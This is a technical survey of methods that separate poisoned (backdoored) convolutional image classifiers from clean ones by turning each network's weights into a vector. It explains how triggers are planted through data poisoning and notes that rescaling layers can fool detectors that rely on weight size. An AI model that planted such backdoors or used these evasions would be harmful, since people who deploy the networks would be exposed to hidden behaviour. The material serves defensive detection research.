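# Representing CNNs of different architectures in a common vector space to separate poisoned from clean models

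## Poisoned networks and detection by classifying models

A poisoned neural network, also called a backdoored or trojaned network, works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. It then gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. People who download trained networks, or pay someone else to train them, want to find the poisoned ones before using them. One way is to train a second program, a detector, on many networks already known to be poisoned or clean so that it learns to tell them apart. The detector needs each network represented as a list of numbers, and all the lists must have the same length even though the networks have different architectures.

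### What a convolutional network computes

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class it was trained to recognize. In a convolutional layer, a filter, or small grid of weights, passes over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The results from one filter form a channel, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each filter in the next convolutional layer takes all of these channels as input, so later layers can detect combinations of simpler patterns. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grids. The last layers are fully connected, meaning that every neuron has a weight for every value in the previous layer. A final function, softmax, turns the last layer's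 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced this kind of attack on image classifiers, write the output of layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases, and $\phi$ is the activation function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their smallest example reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 grey images. It has a convolutional layer of 16 filters and another of 32, all of them 5×5, with pooling after each, and then fully connected layers of 512 and 10 neurons. That comes to about 281,000 weights and biases, more than nine tenths of them in the first fully connected layer.

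Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions on labelled images as close as possible to the labels. The designer chooses the architecture beforehand: the number of layers, the width of each, how they connect and which activation function they use. A customer who ordered one architecture and received another would notice, so the attacker has to fit the hidden behaviour into the weights.

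### How an attacker plants a trigger

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker puts the trigger on some of the training images, gives those images the label the attacker wants (the target class), and trains the network in the ordinary way. For a trigger that covers a patch of the image, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the altered image as

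$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $x$ is the original, $p$ holds the trigger's pixels, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere.

Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, trained 225 clean and 225 poisoned MNIST networks, all sharing an architecture very similar to the one just described. For the poisoned networks, they added a 4×4-pixel white patch to the lower right corner of images of zeros and labelled those images 9. The clean networks averaged 99.02% accuracy and the poisoned ones 98.85%. When the patch was present, the attack succeeded 99.92% of the time.

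The gap in accuracy is 0.17 percentage points, or 17 of the 10,000 images in MNIST's test set. Hossain and Oates do not state whether unpatched zeros also stayed in the training data, but the poisoned networks must still have recognised ordinary zeros, because zeros are about a tenth of the digits and a network that could not recognise them could not get much above 90% accuracy.

Gu and colleagues had already found a similarly small gap, sometimes in the poisoned network's favour. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. Compared with a network trained on clean data, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairings it fell by 0.05. A buyer who accepts any network with high enough accuracy on held-out images will therefore accept these, because the held-out images don't contain the trigger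 that activates the planted behaviour. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A 4×4 patch of black and white pixels on an MNIST image has about 41 million combinations of pattern and position, and the buyer does not know that the trigger is a patch, or what size it is.

The same procedure worked on photographs of road signs. Gu and colleagues poisoned a US sign detector so that it classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also retrained a poisoned US network on Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded network would. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. A clean network retrained the same way fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so most of the poisoned network's drop came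 from the trigger still working after retraining.

Later attackers varied nearly every part of this method. Some blend a faint pattern into the whole image, and others edit the weights directly without touching the training data. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every label instead of sending every input to a single target class, so a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. A detector trained to recognise one kind of poisoning may therefore not recognise another.

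### Treating a network as a training example

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes dataset-level detection, which examines the training data, input-level detection, which checks whether a given input triggers hidden behaviour, and model-level detection, which gives one verdict on a whole network. Model-level detection suits someone who has downloaded a finished network, since they usually have no training data to examine and may want a verdict before any real input arrives.

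At that level the problem can take the form of ordinary supervised learning, with networks in the place where images would normally be. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, start from a set of pairs $(f_n, c_n)$, where $f_n$ is a trained network and $c_n$ is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The aim is a classifier that gives the right label for networks outside the set. In practice it has two parts:

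$$f \;\longmapsto\; r(f) \in \mathbb{R}^d \;\longmapsto\; h(r(f)) \in [0,1].$$

The map $r$ turns a network into a vector of $d$ numbers, its representation. The detector $h$ turns that vector into a score for how likely the network is to be poisoned. Nearly all the difficulty is in designing $r$, and $h$ can be a standard classifier such as a logistic regression or a random forest.

Kolouri and colleagues explain that networks have no common format, since they differ in depth, number of neurons and activation function. The networks a detector is used on may also have target classes and triggers unlike any in its training set. A useful $r$ has to handle both kinds of variation and still keep whatever trace the poisoning left.

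Even with a single architecture, the raw weights would be a poor choice of $r$. Hossain and Oates had 400 networks to train their detector on. With several hundred thousand weights per network and 400 labels, a linear classifier can almost always find a combination of weights that fits the labels perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with poisoning. Adding examples is slow because each one requires training another network. Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each of their larger experiments, whereas an image classifier would have tens of thousands of training images.

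A defender who cannot find a suitable collection of labelled networks, called a model zoo, can train one. Xu and colleagues do this with shadow models, which the defender trains on a small clean dataset for the same task as the suspect network. Some are trained normally, and others are poisoned with triggers drawn at random from a broad range of shapes, sizes and target labels. Shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect network, so the defender needs little data. In these experiments, the defender's clean set was 2% of the size of the suspect network's training set. The detector learns only from attacks the defender thought of, which is a weakness. Kolouri and colleagues guard against the crudest version of this problem by using ten triggers for the training networks and ten others for the test networks, so that a detector cannot succeed by memorising particular patches.

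The main alternative is trigger reconstruction, which searches a suspect network, class by class, for the smallest input change that pushes all inputs into that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target class. This method needs no labelled networks, but the search must be repeated for every suspect network. Yu and colleagues put the running time of Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, at more than eight days for a network with 250 classes.

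The defender's access to the suspect network limits the choice of representation. Xu and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the network's structure and parameters. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and see the probability the network assigns to each class. Any representation computed from weights therefore needs white-box access, but black-box access is enough for one built from the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, called probes.

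### TrojAI and its model sets

Most early experiments kept the architecture fixed, or nearly so, within each dataset. The TrojAI programme made this hard to continue. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA describes its purpose as detecting trojans in a completed AI system before anyone deploys it. In the programme's scenario, somebody else built the network and the original training data is unavailable.

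The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators generated 19,264 trained models, about half of them poisoned, for tasks including image classification, malware detection and language modelling. For each round, they published a labelled training set of networks and withheld a test set. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines so that nobody could inspect the test networks by hand.

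The first round, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, had 1,000 training networks that sorted artificial traffic signs into five classes. Half were poisoned, with a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger, and all were more than 99% accurate. The architectures were ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Because of a software bug, four of the networks labelled as poisoned had no trigger.

NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* followed two months later, with 1,104 training networks and more than twenty architectures, from the compact SqueezeNet to the much larger VGG family. The number of classes now ranged from 5 to 25, so the networks' outputs also differed in length. Some triggers were polygons and others were photographic filters that changed the colours of the whole image.

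If the 1,104 networks were spread evenly across architectures, a separate detector for each architecture would have had only about fifty training examples, about twenty-five of them poisoned. To learn from the whole set at once, a team needed a representation that put networks as different as SqueezeNet and VGG into the same vector space. NIST drew its 144 test networks from the same distribution as the training networks, so a good score showed that a detector could handle a mixture of architectures it had seen, but not whether it could handle a new one.

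### Scoring a detector

Two scores recur in this literature. Cross-entropy loss treats the detector's output as a probability. If $y$ is 1 for a poisoned network and 0 for a clean one, and $p$ is the probability of poisoning that the detector gives, the loss for that network is

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

averaged over all the networks in the test. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. The penalty for confident mistakes is steep. Giving a clean network a 0.9 probability of being poisoned costs 2.3, giving it 0.999 costs 6.9, and giving it exactly 1 costs infinity.

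AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC in some papers), depends only on how the detector's scores rank the networks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two poisoned networks score 0.40 and 0.45 and two clean ones score 0.10 and 0.20. The AUC is 1 because both poisoned networks score higher than both clean ones, but a user who flagged only networks scoring above 0.5 would miss both poisoned ones. The cross-entropy loss is a mediocre 0.51, which reflects this problem.

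TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main score and later switched to AUC. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right about which networks were poisoned but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent considerable effort adjusting them, for instance by clipping extreme values to avoid the largest penalties. Scoring by AUC makes these adjustments unnecessary.

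AUC also doesn't account for how rare poisoned networks are. About half the networks in TrojAI's sets were poisoned, and the share in a public repository is presumably far lower. A detector that flags every poisoned network and 5% of the clean ones has an AUC of at least 0.95. If one network in a thousand were poisoned, that detector would raise about fifty false alarms for every poisoned network it caught.

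## Why the weights of two networks cannot be compared directly

The most direct way to represent a trained network is to flatten it, which means writing all its weights and biases, layer by layer, as one long vector. Flattened vectors from different architectures cannot be compared directly for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one problem tends not to fix the others.

### Unequal length

The MNIST network of Hossain and Oates has 16 and then 32 filters of 5×5, and a wider version could have 32 and then 64. If the filters never overhang the edge of the image and each pooling layer halves the sides of the grid, a 28×28 image becomes a 24×24 grid after the first convolution, 12×12 after pooling, 8×8 after the second convolution and 4×4 after the second pooling. The first fully connected layer then has 4×4×32 = 512 inputs in the original network and 4×4×64 = 1,024 in the wider one.

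| Layer | Narrow network (16 and 32 filters) | Wide network (32 and 64 filters) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16×25 + 16 = 416 | 32×25 + 32 = 832 |
| Second convolution | 32×16×25 + 32 = 12,832 | 64×32×25 + 64 = 51,264 |
| First fully connected layer | 512×512 + 512 = 262,656 | 1,024×512 + 512 = 524,800 |
| Output layer | 512×10 + 10 = 5,130 | 512×10 + 10 = 5,130 |
| Total parameters | 281,034 | 582,026 |

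Padding the narrow network's vector with 300,992 zeros makes the two vectors the same length, but their positions still don't correspond. Entry 417 is the first weight of the second convolution in the narrow vector, but part of the seventeenth filter of the first convolution in the wide one. The narrow network's output layer lines up with weights from the wide network's first fully connected layer. A classifier can also tell the two architectures apart perfectly from the padding zeros alone.

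Cutting the wide vector down to 281,034 numbers is no better, because it removes the whole output layer and more than half of the first fully connected layer. The output layer contains the weights that produce the target class's score, so it is a plausible place to look for poisoning. Cutting from the front instead would remove every convolutional filter, including the ones that act directly on the trigger's pixels.

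A more careful version pads each layer separately so that corresponding layers line up. For example, the narrow network's second convolution fills part of a slot big enough for the wide network's second convolution. This works only if both networks have the same sequence of layers, and the blocks of zeros still show which network is narrower.

Input size and class count also change the length of the weight vector. Given 32×32 colour images, the narrow design has 429,290 parameters, because each first-layer filter needs 75 weights instead of 25 and the first fully connected layer has 800 inputs. Each extra class adds 513 parameters to the output layer. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a separate linear classifier for each architecture on flattened weights. They count two networks as having the same architecture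 if the layer types, the connections and the sizes of all the weight arrays match. When only a few arrays differ, as in the output layer when class counts differ, they leave those arrays out. Padding the output layers to the same size would not make them comparable, because class 3 may be one road sign in the first network and a different sign in the second.

### Unequal depth and wiring

The narrow and wide networks at least have the same four layers of weights, but in general a layer's number is a poor guide to what it does. The MNIST networks have no fifth convolution. In VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutions, the fifth maps 128 channels to 256 and has 294,912 filter weights, while in ResNet-18 it maps 64 channels to 64 and has 36,864.

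The defender can instead count layers back from the output. Hossain and Oates kept only the final 30 layers of the larger networks they tested, and *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) also keeps a fixed number of final layers, reducing each to 2,000 numbers. This aligns the networks' output layers, but the correspondence weakens further back. The shortest network in the collection also limits how many layers the defender can keep, and a deep network loses its earliest filters.

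Some architectures also have parts that others lack. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. A skip connection usually has no weights, but it needs a small convolution where the number of channels changes. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) counts 20 convolutions in ResNet-18. Three of them are on skip connections and have no counterpart in VGG-16.

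ResNets have normalisation layers, which the original VGG networks don't, and these layers are structured differently from convolutions. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) distinguishes layers that mix channels from layers that act on each channel separately. A convolution from 64 channels to 64 mixes them, so it needs a small grid of weights for each of the 4,096 pairs of input and output channels. The normalisation layer after it acts on each channel separately, so it needs only one scale and one shift per channel, or 128 numbers. Putting those numbers in a slot meant for a convolution would make the two networks' weight vectors the same length, but the values in that slot would still have different roles in each network.

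### Hidden units in no fixed order

Two networks with identical architectures still pose a problem, because the hidden units in a layer (neurons in a fully connected layer, filters in a convolutional one) come in no particular order. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden units, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\phi(3x) + 5\cdot\phi(-2x).$$

The network $\phi(3x) + 5\phi(-2x)$ has the weight vector $(3, -2, 1, 5)$, with the incoming weights first. Swapping its two hidden units changes all four coordinates, giving $(-2, 3, 5, 1)$, but leaves the function the same because addition doesn't depend on order. Averaging the two vectors gives $(0.5, 0.5, 3, 3)$, which represents a different function. If $\phi$ is ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the original network outputs 10 at $x=-1$ and the averaged one outputs 0. A classifier that compares a suspect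 network with the average of the poisoned networks' weights may therefore be comparing it with a network that behaves like none of the poisoned ones.

The general rule uses a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the entries of a vector. If the defender replaces $w_i$ with $Pw_i$, $b_i$ with $Pb_i$ and $w_{i+1}$ with $w_{i+1}P^\top$, the next layer receives

$$w_{i+1}P^\top\phi(Pw_i a_{i-1} + Pb_i) = w_{i+1}P^\top P\,\phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i) = w_{i+1}a_i,$$

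exactly as before. The first step works because $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, and the second because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Channels in a CNN obey the same rule. In the narrow MNIST network, each channel leaving the second pooling layer feeds 16 inputs of the first fully connected layer, so those 16 columns of weights have to move together.

Each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the others, so *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) defines the full set of reorderings as a product with one factor per hidden layer. For the narrow network, this gives 16!·32!·512!, or about $10^{1215}$, weight vectors that compute the same function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number for ResNet-50 at $10^{55109}$ and point out that only the random seed determines which ordering a training run reaches.

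The ResNet-50 figure is the count if each of the 49 convolutions on the main path could reorder its channels independently. Skip connections prevent this because they add each channel of one grid to the same-numbered channel of another, so both grids must be reordered in the same way. With this constraint, the count falls to roughly $10^{25600}$. In ResNet-18, Kozyra and Bronstein find only 12 independent orderings, three at each of the widths 64, 128, 256 and 512. The number of harmless reorderings is still enormous, and a method for cancelling them out needs the network's wiring to identify them.

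Differences in unit order can severely impair detection. Huster and colleagues' linear detector scored an AUC of 0.54, barely above chance, on MNIST CNNs trained from random initial weights. Sorting the weights in each array by size, which makes unit order irrelevant, raised the AUC to 0.87. On image networks from a later TrojAI round, the detector scored between 0.96 and 1.0 without sorting. All networks of a given architecture in that round had started from the same pretrained network before fine-tuning, so their hidden units had presumably kept the same order.

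Flattening can still work when the order of the units is unknown. The same unsorted detector scored 1.0 on ResNets trained from random weights on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A linear classifier can give every weight in a layer the same coefficient, and the resulting sum is the same in any order. If poisoning changes that sum, the detector can use it to identify poisoned models.

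Another possible fix is to reorder one network's units to match another's. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the reordering that brings the weights closest is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so no efficient exact method is known. Their approximate method improves the match one layer at a time and usually finishes within minutes, but it requires two networks of the same architecture, since 16 filters can't be matched one to one with 32. Even for networks of the same architecture, Huster and colleagues found that aligning them before detection did not reliably beat sorting.

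### Scale, sign and activation function

Activation functions allow further changes that leave a network's behaviour alone. In the tiny network, double the first unit's incoming weight from 3 to 6 and halve its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.5. With ReLU the output is the same for every $x$, because $\phi(ax) = a\,\phi(x)$ for any positive $a$. With tanh, a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1, doubling doesn't cancel like this, but flipping both signs does, because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect the known changes of this kind, and these are the ones most relevant to CNNs:

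| Part of the network | Change that leaves the output the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden units that share an activation function | Reorder them along with their connections |
| ReLU | Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $a>0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$ |
| tanh | Flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
| Batch normalisation | Multiply a channel's incoming weights by $a>0$, with no change to the next layer |
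| Softmax | Add the same amount to every class's score |

The narrow MNIST network has 16 + 32 + 512 = 560 hidden units, so with ReLU it has 560 positive factors that can be set freely. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, doesn't interfere with this rescaling, because doubling every value in a block doubles the largest. Flipping signs, however, changes which value max pooling selects. If the same network used tanh, only its 512 fully connected neurons could flip, which still leaves $2^{512}$ sign patterns. An attacker can also easily use rescaling to disturb a detector that relies on the size of the weights, since multiplying one layer by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the poisoned network's behavior unchanged.

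The weights don't record which activation function the network uses. The tiny network's four numbers give 10 at $x=-1$ with ReLU and about 3.8 with tanh. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) therefore treats a network as a pair $(G, \theta)$, where $\theta$ holds the weights and biases and $G$ describes the computation, including the activation in each layer. $G$ also determines which weight differences can be ignored. A representation should ignore sign flips in a tanh network but not in a ReLU network, where they usually change the function.

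Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, any two weight vectors that compute the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips. The table is incomplete for ReLU networks, which have other duplicates. For example, a ReLU unit whose input never rises above zero always outputs zero, and many different incoming weights produce this result.

These symmetries do not explain all the differences between two trained networks. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trained pairs of small CNNs from different random starts and attached the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. They allowed only reordering and positive rescaling of channels at the join. The combined network lost less than about 10% in accuracy at most layers, but an unrestricted linear map at the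 join did noticeably better. The two networks had learned similar features but divided them among units differently, so even perfectly undoing the reordering and rescaling would leave coordinates that only roughly correspond.

### What a common representation has to do

These obstacles and the detector's purpose impose several requirements on the map $r$ from networks to vectors. As before, $y$ is the label.

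1. Fixed length. $r(G,\theta)$ has the same number of coordinates, $d$, for every architecture $G$.
2. Invariance to relabelling. If $g$ is a reordering that leaves the function of $G$ unchanged, then $r(G, g\theta) = r(G,\theta)$. Ideally the same holds for the rescalings and sign flips that $G$ allows.
3. Common meaning. Coordinate $j$ measures the same property in every network, so that a high value is evidence of the same thing in SqueezeNet as in VGG.
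4. Retention of the trace. Poisoned and clean networks of the same architecture still receive different vectors.
5. No architecture cue. Once the label is known, the vector carries no further information about the architecture: $p(r \mid y, G) = p(r \mid y)$.

General research on learning from weights has concentrated on the first three requirements. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that encoders that ignore the symmetries often fail to generalise across architectures, and they consider the problem of handling different architectures while respecting permutation symmetry largely unsolved. Much of this research is about predicting a network's accuracy, and knowing the architecture helps with that. The last requirement matters more in poisoning detection, because an attacker can plant a trigger in almost any architecture.

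### Why the requirements conflict

Any one requirement is easy to satisfy alone. Flattening the weights into a vector keeps the whole trace of poisoning but fails nearly every other requirement. Mapping every network to the zero vector meets every requirement except keeping that trace. Useful representations fall between these extremes, and none of them fully meets every requirement.

Invariant representations tend to lose information about which weights belong together. Swapping only the outgoing weights of the tiny network changes $(3, -2, 1, 5)$ to $(3, -2, 5, 1)$. With ReLU, the output at $x=1$ rises from 3 to 15. But each layer still contains the same two numbers, so any representation that treats a layer as an unordered collection of weights, including sorted weights, gives both networks the same vector. A trigger may depend on such a pairing, for example between a filter that responds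 to the patch and a strong path from that filter to the target class.

Encoding the network as a graph can preserve the pairings while ignoring the order of units, but it takes a lot of computing resources. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that the resources most such methods need grow with the number of parameters, and that earlier symmetry-aware methods had, with one exception, been applied only to networks with tens of thousands of parameters. The narrow MNIST network has 281,034, and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million. Feeding every network the same probes and comparing the outputs avoids the symmetries, since two weight vectors that compute the same function give the same responses. But it captures only the behaviour that those probes bring out, and a poisoned network may respond normally to all of them.

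Comparable measurements can also reveal the architecture. The starting weights of ReLU networks commonly have standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. In the second convolution, that gives 0.071 for the narrow network and 0.050 for the wide one. Training changes these values, but some of the gap may well remain. In that case, a detector that uses the spread of a layer's weights would respond to width as well as, or instead of, poisoning.

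A detector can use a cue like this to score well without detecting poisoning. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of VGG and SqueezeNet networks, with 70% of the VGGs and 30% of the SqueezeNets poisoned. A detector that ranks every VGG above every SqueezeNet has an AUC of 0.70 even if it can't tell poisoned from clean networks within either architecture. Balancing the labels within each architecture removes this shortcut. It doesn't help with an unseen architecture, whose typical weight spread might put all its networks, clean and poisoned, on the same side of the detector's threshold.

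Removing every architecture cue also has a drawback, because the strength of the trace may depend on the architecture. In a TrojAI round of language models, Huster and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of task and architecture. For question answering, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex DistilBERT and Electra. They take this as support for an earlier conjecture that spare capacity helps to hide a trigger. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three architectures on one task, and none of them is a CNN. But if the conjecture holds for image networks too, a faint trace in a large network may be as suspicious as a strong one in a small network, and a detector with no information about network size could not adjust for this.

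## Summary statistics and sorted weights

The simplest way to get equally long vectors from networks of different widths is to describe each array of weights by a few numbers that don't depend on the order of its entries. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, used a recipe of this kind, known in later work as StatNN, to predict a network's accuracy without running it. For an array $T$ with entries $w_1,\dots,w_n$, they compute

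$$S(T) = (\mu,\ \sigma^2,\ q_0,\ q_{25},\ q_{50},\ q_{75},\ q_{100}), \qquad \mu=\frac1n\sum_i w_i, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i (w_i-\mu)^2,$$

where $q_p$ is the $p$-th percentile, so $q_0$ is the smallest entry, $q_{50}$ the median and $q_{100}$ the largest. Each layer has one array of weights and one of biases, which makes 14 numbers per layer and 56 for a network with four layers. The narrow and wide MNIST networks both shrink from hundreds of thousands of parameters to 56 numbers.

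Giving two networks' vectors the same length does not make their entries comparable. For example, splitting the second hidden unit of the ReLU network $\phi(3x)+5\phi(-2x)$ into two equal halves gives $\phi(3x)+2.5\phi(-2x)+2.5\phi(-2x)$, which is wider but has the same output for every input.

| Array | Entries | Mean | Variance | Percentiles 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, two units | 3, −2 | 0.5 | 6.25 | −2, −0.75, 0.5, 1.75, 3 |
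| Incoming, three units | 3, −2, −2 | −0.33 | 5.56 | −2, −2, −2, 0.5, 3 |
| Outgoing, two units | 1, 5 | 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Outgoing, three units | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1.75, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change any row of statistics, but widening the network changes most rows, so the vectors still reveal the architecture.

The recipe works very well for predicting accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 small CNNs of one architecture, with 4,970 parameters each, on four image datasets. They gave the statistics to a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. On networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the predictions from 56 statistics had an $R^2$ of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Predictions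 from all 4,970 parameters had an $R^2$ of 0.970. The statistics probably did better because decision trees can't easily sort weights to find percentiles, and because a predictor with shorter input vectors can be trained on fewer examples.

However, accuracy is much easier to predict than poisoning. The CIFAR-10 networks ranged from chance to 56% accuracy, and networks that differ that much in accuracy probably have visibly different weights. Hossain and Oates's poisoned and clean MNIST networks differed in accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points.

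### Norms and singular values

Huster and colleagues tested whether poisoned networks have larger weights than clean ones, since a poisoned network must react strongly to a small trigger. They used ResNets from TrojAI's September 2022 image round and measured weight size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norm classified the networks with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. A random forest given each array's norm separately reached 64%, so the separate norms contain a weak signal of poisoning that averaging removes.

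Singular values keep more of an array's structure. To compute them for a convolution, the defender first writes its weights as a matrix, for example with one row per filter. The singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ then measure how much the matrix stretches its input along different directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, and the stable rank, $\sum_k s_k^2 / s_1^2$, is a smoother version of the same count. Consider

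$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices contain two ones and two zeros, so they have the same mean, variance and percentiles. But their singular values differ, being 1 and 1 for the left matrix and $\sqrt2$ and 0 for the right one. Reordering rows or columns doesn't change singular values, so these values don't depend on the order of hidden units, yet they keep some information about which weights within a layer belong together. They don't capture how one layer's weights pair up with the next layer's. Wider layers also have more singular values, so a detector has to use the largest few or summarise them with statistics.

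A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) fed features like these to gradient boosting machines and random forests. Reese and colleagues list the team's results for seven rounds. The AUC was between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of them, which covered malware detection, reinforcement learning and language. The only listed round with image networks, which was for object detection, had an AUC of 0.75. That round was unusually hard because its test networks had different triggers from the training networks. It also took about 34 hours, compared with ten minutes for the first malware round, partly because the team computed singular values for many arrays.

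### Networks with different numbers of layers

Computing statistics layer by layer gives a vector whose length doesn't depend on the width of the layers but still depends on the depth of the network. With 14 statistics per layer, a 20-layer network has 280 numbers and a four-layer network has 56.

One solution is to use only layers that every network has. The final layer of any CNN classifier gives 14 statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on these statistics from their small CNNs and applied it, without adjustment, to 216 much larger ResNets. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well it ranked the ResNets by test accuracy. For ResNets of three widths, $\tau$ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. It was 0.93 when the predictor had statistics from all four layers and the test networks shared the training architecture.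 Some information about accuracy therefore carries over to an unseen architecture, but much of it is lost. Adding the first convolution, which every CNN also has, raised $R^2$ on the small networks from 0.941 to 0.971. Statistics from these two layers would still not capture any trace of poisoning in the layers between them.

Pooling the weights from all layers discards the information about which layer each weight came from. With seven statistics for the whole network instead of 56, $R^2$ fell from 0.984 to 0.914. Large layers also dominate pooled statistics, so in the narrow MNIST network the percentiles would mostly describe the first fully connected layer.

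A TrojAI team at the research institute SRI International pooled more carefully. It made 100-bin histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues and passed them to a network designed to ignore the order of the layers. In its simplest form, such a network computes

$$r = \frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} g(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the histograms for layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $g$ is a small network applied to every layer. The length of $r$ doesn't depend on $L$. The team wanted its detector to work on unseen architectures, and reasoned that a trojan in one part of a network often affects the behaviour of the whole.

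The detector's AUC was 0.68 on the September 2022 image round, where the linear detector of Huster and colleagues, trained separately for each architecture, scored 0.99. Reese and colleagues suggest that layer order may matter after all, and that histograms may hold too little information. Averaging could also dilute the trace, since a change confined to one layer moves the average by a quarter of its size in a four-layer network and by a fiftieth in a fifty-layer one. Reese and colleagues list no separate score for this approach on unseen architectures, which it was meant to handle.

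Padding the shorter vector with zeros keeps the layers separate but has the same drawbacks as padding raw weights. Positions don't correspond across architectures, and the zeros reveal the architecture. A decision tree can use the zeros to sort networks by depth and then learn different rules for each depth. In effect, this trains a separate detector for each depth on fewer examples, with no suitable rules for depths absent from training.

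### Deep and large networks

The trace that poisoning leaves may also depend on the network's depth. Reese and colleagues conclude that poisoning a shallow network tends to change particular layers noticeably, so simple statistics or singular values can detect it. For deep networks, where the changes may be smaller and spread over many layers, they recommend more sophisticated features, such as those from the Hessian.

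The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. Reordering the hidden units leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the largest few could serve as a fixed-length representation. However, the loss depends on labelled images, so the defender needs some data as well as the weights. The matrix has about 79 billion entries for the narrow MNIST network, so the defender has to estimate its eigenvalues without writing it out. The ICSI results come from features of the weights alone, so they don't measure how much the Hessian would add.

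The ICSI team's detection accuracy fell as the networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. The team thinks that larger networks have more spare capacity to hide a trigger, as Huster and colleagues suggested for RoBERTa. Reese and colleagues warn that other factors could be involved. Larger networks produce more features, so the detector needs more training examples, and ResNets may show clearer signs of poisoning than VGG networks do. Reese and colleagues also caution that a method that works on ResNets may need significant adaptation for VGG networks.

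### Sorted weights and a linear classifier

Five percentiles describe an array only coarsely. Sorting the array instead keeps every value, and Huster and colleagues compare the result to a very fine set of quantiles. Their linear detector has one coordinate per parameter, and they train it as follows:

1. Group the labelled networks by architecture and leave out any arrays whose sizes differ within a group.
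2. If all the networks in a group started from the same pretrained network, subtract that network's weights.
3. Divide each array by its standard deviation. For networks trained from random weights, also sort it.
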